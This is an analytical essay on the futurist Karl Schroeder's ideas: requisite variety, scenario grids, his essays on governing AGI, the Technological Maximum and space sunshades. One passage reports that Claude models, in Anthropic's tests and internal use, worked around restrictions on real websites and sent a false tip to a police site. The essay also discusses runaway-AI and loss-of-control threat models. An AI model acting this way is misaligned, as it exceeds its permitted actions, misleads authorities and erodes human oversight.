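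*Urlia* draws on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Schroeder's version is that a control system needs at least as many degrees of freedom as the system it models. A simple case shows why. Suppose that a crisis can develop in twelve ways, and that under any single response each of the twelve would end differently. A commander with only one response faces twelve possible results. With three responses, and the skill to choose correctly among them, the commander can cut the number to four but no further:

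*results* ≥ *ways the crisis can develop* ÷ *available responses*

Guaranteeing one particular result would take twelve responses. The alternative is to reduce the number of ways the crisis can develop, as martial law does by imposing a curfew and a military governor. Schroeder calls this radical simplification. *Urlia* explores whether the Canadians can avoid it by adding responses, using new tools for communication and coordination to draw on other government departments, foreign partners and the public.

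The law is a good argument against relying on a rigid chain of command, but it doesn't show that the alternative will work. It sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't provide a way to choose among them, and choosing gets harder as more organisations take part. A crowd can also create more ways for things to go wrong, as the false messages in *Zefra* show. The book's other idea, the "wicked problem", raises a further difficulty because people cannot agree on what such a problem is. Ashby's commander knows which result to aim for, but in Urlia the aid agencies, the local government and the army may each want a different one, and having more responses available won't resolve that disagreement.

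### Can an army look thirty years ahead?

When news of the second commission broke, some people derided it. Schroeder's post *Cat out of bag* sums up their complaint, which was that the army couldn't look thirty years into the future when it couldn't tell what it was doing next week. He replied that planning only a few months ahead is like painting your windshield black and driving onto the highway, and that you should look as far as you can, even through fog. He added that the French built the Maginot Line because they were planning for the last war, while the Germans planned for the next one and developed the Blitzkrieg.

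The windshield comparison works if some of the future can be foreseen, and the army's own record on that is mixed. Godefroy describes a 1949 article predicting that the infantry of 1965 would travel entirely by air and wear self-sealing suits that worked underwater, and that the overloaded soldier in clumsy boots would be gone. The army was still trying to lighten the load in 2005. Godefroy also says that nobody in the late 1980s foresaw Canadian troops in the Balkans and Afghanistan. But he credits Bruce Powe's 1968 novel *Killing Ground* with foreshadowing the crisis of 1970, when separatist kidnappings brought soldiers onto the streets of Quebec.

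The French planners behind the Maginot Line looked ahead, correctly expected another German attack and spent years preparing for it. But they misjudged where the main blow would fall in 1940, and it came through the Ardennes, north of the main fortifications. Their mistake is a reason to prepare for several futures rather than look further into one. It also suggests a better answer to the critics, that an army can practise adapting without knowing what is coming. Officers who had argued over how to respond to a faked massacre would have been better prepared for one in any country.

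### The degree and the consulting

After *Zefra*, Schroeder went back to school at what is now OCAD University in Toronto and completed a master's degree in Strategic Foresight and Innovation in 2011. He told io9 that students learned to design products and processes, with attention to how innovation happens in business and science, and that graduates could help companies or governments cope with change. His thesis was on the use of fictional narratives in foresight, as he mentions in *LA Keynote on Sept. 30* (2015). He and the novelist Madeline Ashby later persuaded Kathryn Cramer to apply to OCAD. Cramer's research project there, *A Thousand Futures*, found that science fiction and professional foresight mostly operate independently, so Schroeder's combination of the two is fairly unusual.

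After graduating, he used his author's biography for *Escaping the Default Future When Writing Science Fiction* to advertise himself as a professional futurist available for talks, workshops and consulting. In September 2015 he spoke at the Foresight & Trends conference in Los Angeles, where he planned to outline three imaginary novels, each built around one emerging trend. By 2020 he was co-chair of the Canadian node of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, and a research fellow at Human Futures Studio, according to MIT Technology Review.

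### Four futures from two questions

The best-known way of building scenarios is the two-by-two grid, which Schroeder calls the quadrant approach. As his newsletter essay *Express Elevator* explains, researchers first scan for weak signals, which are early hints that something is changing. They reduce these to a few drivers, the larger forces behind the signals, and choose two. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using The Future* (2025) specifies that the two should be critical uncertainties, so a trend that everybody expects to continue would be a poor choice. Each driver becomes an axis running from low to high, and crossing the axes produces four possible futures, which the researchers develop through analysis and storytelling.

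Schroeder's example is a grid with the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the range and flexibility of human thought, on one axis and the degree of environmental collapse on the other. A coastal city could use the grid to decide whether to build a sea wall. If the wall is worth having in all four futures, the city can build it. If it is worth having only where collapse is severe, the city might buy the land now and watch for signs of which future is coming.

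In Schroeder's experience, teams often fail to use all four. They write up only the two most dramatic, which in his example would be severe collapse with AGI and severe collapse without it. He objects that this is lopsided, but the problem is worse than he suggests because both reports assume severe collapse. The city could learn from them how much AGI matters to its decision, but not how much collapse does, which is what it most needs to know about a sea wall.

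He also complains that scenarios tend to be wholly good or wholly bad. He prefers what he calls an express elevator, a future in which the best and worst happen together. Closing coal plants, for instance, slows global warming but also clears the air of particles that he says are masking about half a degree of warming. In his longest example, drones and electric aircraft replace cars. Forests and migration routes return where the highways were, but everyone whose job depended on cars is out of work. The grid already allows such mixtures, such as a future with AGI and a ruined environment, so he is objecting mainly to how people write up the scenarios.

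The grid works best when its two drivers are independent, but these may not be, because AGI could speed up the development of clean energy or consume a great deal of power. If they aren't, one of the four futures might be very unlikely yet get as much space as the others. Two axes also leave out most of what could change. FoAM's *scenario methods* compares the grid with three other techniques and finds that the grid keeps attention on alternative outcomes for one issue at one scale. One of those techniques, causal layered analysis, is better at uncovering the beliefs that shape how people see an issue.

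Schroeder's view of prediction seems to have shifted as he trained. Around 2009 he told io9 that a science-fiction writer never has to be right, and that he wanted to move from clever scenarios to "rigorous predictions". The Copenhagen Institute holds that scenarios can never be predictions, because there are always several competing ones. By 2014 Schroeder was distinguishing foresight from fiction by its purpose of helping people make decisions now. On that view, a scenario that turns out wrong can still have been useful if it was plausible enough to be worth preparing for.

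Scenario fiction fits this view awkwardly, because a grid presents a client with four futures without favouring any, whereas a novel presents one in detail, with characters to care about. In its conclusion to *Zefra*, the army reminds readers that the story is only one possible future and asks them to think of others. Schroeder's plan for Los Angeles, which has three plots instead of one, comes closer to solving the problem, though three outlines are unlikely to hold a general's attention as well as one good story would.

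## Essays on AI and current work

Schroeder now does much of his foresight work in public. He launched a newsletter, *Unapocalyptic*, around 2023, and the directory Reletter listed 125 issues by June 2026. In it he offers "earned" optimism, meaning hope for futures that people could realistically bring about. He says he started the newsletter because nobody else seemed to be saying that the problems of the 21st century will need ideas from the 21st century. In Singularity Weblog's interview *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder*, he took a similar approach to global warming, treating it as a constraint to work within rather than a problem to solve. He asked what beautiful thing the next hundred years would force people to make.

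Schroeder avoided writing about AI in the newsletter for a while because he expected the panic over AI to color how people read anything he wrote. In *Dragged into the AI hype cycle*, he gives in, complaining that people keep asking him to defend one position or another. The essay probably dates from 2023 or 2024. It can't be older than the newsletter, and it mentions a debate at the Millennium Project about governing AI, a subject on which the project was surveying experts in those years.

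### Governing AGI

Schroeder says in the essay that he isn't a technical expert on AI, but he claims expertise in "convincing mythopoetic arguments", which seem to rest on reason and evidence but also retell a myth. He makes such arguments for a living, and he suspects that AI researchers have built their field around one. The standard example of runaway AI is a machine that turns everything into paperclips after someone tells it to make them. Schroeder sees this as a retelling of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, and AGI as a version of the devil or an irresponsible Greek god.

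Finding a myth in an argument is a good reason to check the argument, but true warnings can also resemble old stories. Schroeder's own essay resembles a myth, in which a small class is stealing the world and a newcomer grows up "down in the mud with the kids and the dogs".

He also compares the panic over AGI with the one over nanotechnology in the 1990s, when people feared that tiny self-copying machines would turn the planet into "grey goo". That fear faded, but nobody had built such a machine, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI, according to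 CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). AGI may still never escape human control, but the nanotechnology scare is no longer much of a reason to think so.

Schroeder's main argument starts with ravens and octopuses, which have minds unlike ours but frighten nobody. He reasons that a strange mind therefore can't be what frightens people about AGI, and concludes that they fear a copy of human power that no government directs. On this view, governing AGI is just the general problem of restraining power.

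He is right about the octopus, but his conclusion goes too far. The methods people use to restrain one another depend on human limits. A dictator has one body, grows old and needs thousands of others to obey. Somebody could copy a program onto thousands of machines, and it might not need anyone's obedience. Restraining it could require methods that wouldn't work on a dictator, such as examining its internal workings.

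Schroeder then rejects the idea that a thinking being works tirelessly to maximise its score on a utility function, a rule for rating outcomes. He says real intelligence involves understanding the wider context of a goal and adjusting to it. He prefers enactivism, which treats thinking as part of bodily action. On this view, a bacterium that swims towards glucose is already sorting the world into what matters to it and what doesn't, and human thought is a refined version of the same activity.

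In 2012 he gave a more familiar example to Nikola Danaylov, who runs Singularity Weblog. To catch a high ball, a baseball fielder runs backwards with the glove covering the ball and the arm at a fixed angle to the horizon, instead of calculating where the ball will land.

Schroeder has a point about utility functions. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score better, but the finished model doesn't look up the score and try to raise it. However, an agent can understand the context of a goal without changing the goal, just as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes perfectly and exploit them. The instrumental-goals objection to the Mighty Brick also applies to any agent that pursues some goal persistently, even without a formula for ranking every outcome.

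Schroeder anticipates the objection that if a living thing will change itself in whatever way keeps it in existence, then continuing to exist looks like the ultimate utility function. He answers that the thing that evolves isn't fixed. This answer is better than it may seem, because a score for survival requires a definition of what has to survive. Nokia, for example, began as a wood-pulp mill and became a telephone company, and whether the original business survived depends on how you define it. An agent that kept revising its definition of what has to survive would have no fixed score to maximise.

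But an agent can be dangerous without a fixed utility function. Cyanobacteria had none when they began adding oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago. They were evolving along with their surroundings, as an enactivist would say, and the oxygen probably poisoned much of the life around them. An AGI that kept itself going while redefining itself could do similar damage, and it would be harder to predict than a paperclip maximiser.

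It is also unclear whether an AGI would be an enactive being. Many enactivists tie thought to a body that keeps itself alive, whereas a data centre relies on engineers and a power company. On a strict reading of enactivism, a program might never think, however much it could do. Schroeder doesn't address this, although his case depends on AGI being enactive.

### Boundaries, billionaires and wants

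If thinking extends into a thinker's surroundings, an AGI has no clear boundary. Schroeder says much of his own thinking happens through his phone. An AGI's thinking might happen partly in communications protocols, in company reporting lines and in the minds of people it needs to influence. He concludes that nobody can govern an AGI, or even identify it, as a separate object.

A court could summon Schroeder without first deciding whether his phone is part of his mind. Governments also regulate banks and rivers, whose boundaries are as blurred as AI's, by acting on the parts they can identify and control. AI has plenty of such parts, including data centres with street addresses and companies with directors. The useful part of Schroeder's point is that regulators shouldn't target only the model. They can also control which accounts, money and machines it can reach.

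The next premise is that the very rich own these surroundings. Schroeder cites an estimate, without naming its source, that $5.2 trillion was passing from the people who made it to "an idle billionaire class". If this is a figure for the growth of billionaires' fortunes, as such estimates often are, much of it will reflect rising share prices rather than money taken from anybody's pay. Still, a handful of companies own much of the computing power that AI runs on. Schroeder argues that an AGI developing in their server farms would become the ultimate machine for extracting wealth, even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. He also says that such an AGI is frightening *only* because it would speed up the theft. That is too strong, since a government could use AGI to spy on its citizens, or a small group could use it to design a disease, with no billionaire involved.

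Schroeder therefore calls the question of what an AGI might want "a red herring". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published evidence against this in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, as *Fortune* reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal.

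Claude's tendency to press on past a restriction is a fact about the model, whether or not Claude wants anything. No billionaire was trying to get rich from the false murder tip, and a charity that trained a model the same way could expect the same trouble. Schroeder could reply that competition between rich companies led to that kind of training, and that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which changed the model's surroundings. These replies show only that the surroundings matter as well as the model.

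Schroeder's remedy is to rein in the billionaires and build an open-source AGI "owned by no one and beholden to no one". It would be a conscious equivalent of the free operating system Linux, and its other half would be all of humanity and the rest of life on Earth. He wants it to have its own ambitions and dreams, which is hard to reconcile with his calling its wants a red herring.

Linux is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests. It runs most of the world's servers, including those of the companies he wants to restrain, and many of its developers work for such companies. A free AGI might likewise be most useful to whoever had the most machines to run it on. Nobody could withdraw it once people had copied it, and the attackers that Britain's cyber agency described were already using cheap open models. Limiting concentrated wealth wouldn't make a badly trained model safe, though there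 are good reasons to do it whatever happens with AI.

### Standing and categories

In 2026 Schroeder turned to how politics and law should classify AI. In the subtitle of "Alien Politics", published around March, he tells readers not to worry about AGI or superintelligence and to design a political system that "gives standing to the incomprehensible", according to Reletter. Standing is the recognised right to be heard, which deodands would have in court.

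Courts already let guardians represent babies, which works because everybody knows roughly what babies need. The representative of an incomprehensible being would have to guess what it needs, and whoever chose the representative would gain a good deal of influence. Designing a system to deal with this sounds like one way of worrying about AGI.

Schroeder's *Where Do You Make the Cut?* (May 2026) is about who decides what counts as a person and what counts as a tool. He thinks people worry too much about handing their decisions to chatbots and too little about letting systems they don't control define what is real. He borrows the idea of an Event from the French philosopher Alain Badiou and apologises for mangling it. Unlike a familiar crisis such as a building fire, an Event has no name when it arrives, and existing law doesn't cover it. Schroeder counts the spread of automated decisions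 as an Event because categories such as "employee" and "citizen" come from a world in which humans made the important decisions about other humans.

His first example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. He reads it as an attempt to invent categories while the Event is still going on, and says it defines a process for evaluating risks without defining the risks. The act is more specific than that. It bans named practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and lists high-risk uses, including software that screens job applicants. It also borrows heavily from product-safety law and puts the duties on the companies that make or use a system, so the old categories of product and manufacturer still worked for its drafters.

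The second example is Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern information about themselves and their lands. A community may regard knowledge about its salmon as inseparable from the community. Scientists who measure the salmon, store the results and train a model on them regard the same knowledge as data that anyone may collect. Schroeder says the two sides can't argue properly because they have no shared language. But First Nations in Canada have pressed their case since the late 1990s through principles called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), terms any university lawyer can understand. Schroeder might answer that something is lost when a relationship has to be described as property, which may be true, but that is a different objection from saying the two sides have no shared language.

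He also misstates a World Economic Forum forecast, writing that the forum expects AI to take 92 million jobs by 2030 and create 78 million, a net loss. In its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the forum forecast 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created, a net gain of 78 million. Those figures also cover the effects of several trends, not only AI. The essay's question about who decides doesn't depend on the figures, but Schroeder uses the figures to persuade readers that the question concerns them.

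The warning seems at odds with *Ventus*. Schroeder invented thalience because he wanted machines to form their own categories, but he now warns against letting them decide who is a person, as the Winds did with the settlers. He blames "the AI and the power structure backing it", and the two positions might be compatible if the real danger came from the machines' owners, but the Winds had no owners giving them orders.

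### The Technological Maximum

In his newsletter in March 2025, Schroeder called the idea of a technological singularity ridiculous. Many people who fear AGI expect it to bring such a singularity, in which change becomes too fast for anyone to follow. Schroeder offered an alternative, the Technological Maximum, in which progress is very fast for a time and then levels off once people can have any possible device designed on request.

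Schroeder had explained this to OODA Loop's audience in 2022, using a toaster as an example. Midjourney generates pictures from written prompts. A similar system trained on technical plans instead of pictures could design a toaster when a user asked for something to toast bread. If it could do this for any device, Schroeder said, technology could not advance any further.

In the version he gave Danaylov in 2012, computers would instead put designs through natural selection, testing them against a perfect model of physics and keeping the ones that worked best. A character in *The Sunless Countries* explains that you could then duplicate any machine that anyone in the universe came up with. Schroeder compares the resulting stalemate to the state of life on Earth before humans evolved.

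The older version is better. A system that learned from existing plans would have thousands of toasters to learn from but no commercial fusion power station. Natural selection could overcome that limit, given a perfect physics model and a fast enough computer, but those are large assumptions. Engineers have good equations for airflow but still test aircraft in wind tunnels, because solving the equations in full detail for a whole aircraft takes too much computing.

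Testing is even harder. Devost, the interviewer, wondered how he could trust the toaster not to give him cancer. Even with a perfect model of the toaster, you would need a model of the human body, or years of watching people eat the toast, to find out.

Someone would still have to manufacture what the software designs. If two countries had the same design software but one had a hundred times as many factories, that country would be much more powerful, so the stalemate would only be in knowledge. If a few people owned the factories, the Technological Maximum could worsen the concentration of wealth that Schroeder fears.

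*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the research group Epoch AI, separates two claims that bear on this. The first is that AI could take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Epoch finds this quite plausible, which makes "ridiculous" a poor description of the singularity. The second is that enough expert AI workers could deliver science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. Epoch is less sure of this, because some technologies are much harder to develop than others, whoever does the work. That doubt counts against both a quick singularity and a quick Technological Maximum. Both also start with rapid change, and people living through it would have to govern AI without knowing whether progress was about to level off.

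### Data centres or sunshades

SpaceX has applied for a licence to launch a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Schroeder attacks the plan in "Planetary Bait and Switch" (2026), which the futures researcher Paul Graham Raven quotes and summarises in *week 49 / 2026*. The essay opens on a summer evening in the Canadian north, where smoke from forest fires hides the stars and data centres streak across the sky. Schroeder argues that people were promised a colony on Mars but are getting outer space as a heat sink for "navel-gazing technologies" such as online gambling and AI chat.

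Schroeder thinks the same launches could send a fleet of solar sails a million kilometres towards the Sun to block "a sliver of a percent" of its light. He had written in *Unapocalyptic* in April 2025 that the launches needed to settle Mars would be enough to orbit a sunshade. He also suggests sending remote-controlled machines to the Moon and employing a million people on Earth to build an industry there.

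A rough calculation suggests that the sunshade is at least on the right scale. Cutting sunlight by 1 per cent would cool the Earth by about two degrees, so a 0.3 per cent cut would cool it by about half a degree. The sails would have to cover 0.3 per cent of the Earth's disc, or about 380,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Germany. At ten grams per square metre, they would weigh nearly four million tonnes, whereas a million satellites of a tonne or two each would weigh one or two million. For the sails to cost less than the satellites, as Schroeder expects, they would have to be lighter than this or much cheaper to make.

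The data centres may not be practical either. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, reports that Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory finds the physical constraints prohibitive and expects them to remain so for a long time. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, list chip failure, radiation and crowded orbits among the open problems. If such problems defeat the plan, there will be no mass launches to divert to sunshades.

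Raven, a friend of Schroeder's, objected on 6 December 2026 that the choice between data centres and sails is false. Even when he is being charitable, he finds it hard to imagine that governments and companies wouldn't treat a sunshade as permission to stop cutting emissions. He admits that this sounds cynical, but says the sunshade's supporters are cynical in the same way, since they assume that people won't cut emissions fast enough. Raven thinks the real issue is the kind of society that makes SpaceX and its chief executive seem inevitable.

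The risk he describes is serious, because if emissions continued behind a sunshade that then failed, decades of hidden warming would arrive within years. But cutting emissions too slowly doesn't mean people are ready to give up altogether. Solar power and batteries are now cheap enough that many countries would keep installing them to save money, whatever the temperature. Raven's deeper point is harder to answer, because Schroeder himself argues in his essay on AGI that the danger lies in who holds power. A sunshade launched on SpaceX's rockets would give its owner some control over the planet's temperature.

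### Current work

Schroeder's newest book is *Laika's Ghost* (2026), which collects his stories about Gennady Malianov, a painfully shy Ukrainian nuclear engineer who dismantles leftover Cold War weapons. In one story he meets a killer robot in Vancouver that refuses to kill. In another he pursues two hydrogen bombs that an Azerbaijani beer company may have stolen. The hardcover came out on 13 May 2026 and the e-book on 29 May. FriesenPress, which sells publishing services to authors, produced the book, and Schroeder has thanked his paying subscribers for making it affordable.

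Schroeder announced a new novel, *Nightless*, in April 2025 and invited readers to help build its near-future world, saying that recent events had made him start over. By May he was asking what America might look like in 2045, after Trump. The novel had not appeared as of December 2026, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in an entry updated in May 2026, lists *Stealing Worlds* (2019) as his latest. He also told Markwell that he was extending a short story in which generative AI fabricates the documentation for whole alternative realities, until the internet is useless as a source of information.

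Schroeder described Viv Games to Markwell as an attempt to turn the metaverse, a shared virtual world, from a place of escape into one where people solve problems that are much harder to tackle in the real world. As of December 2026, there is no sign of a released game, and it is unclear whether the venture is still active.
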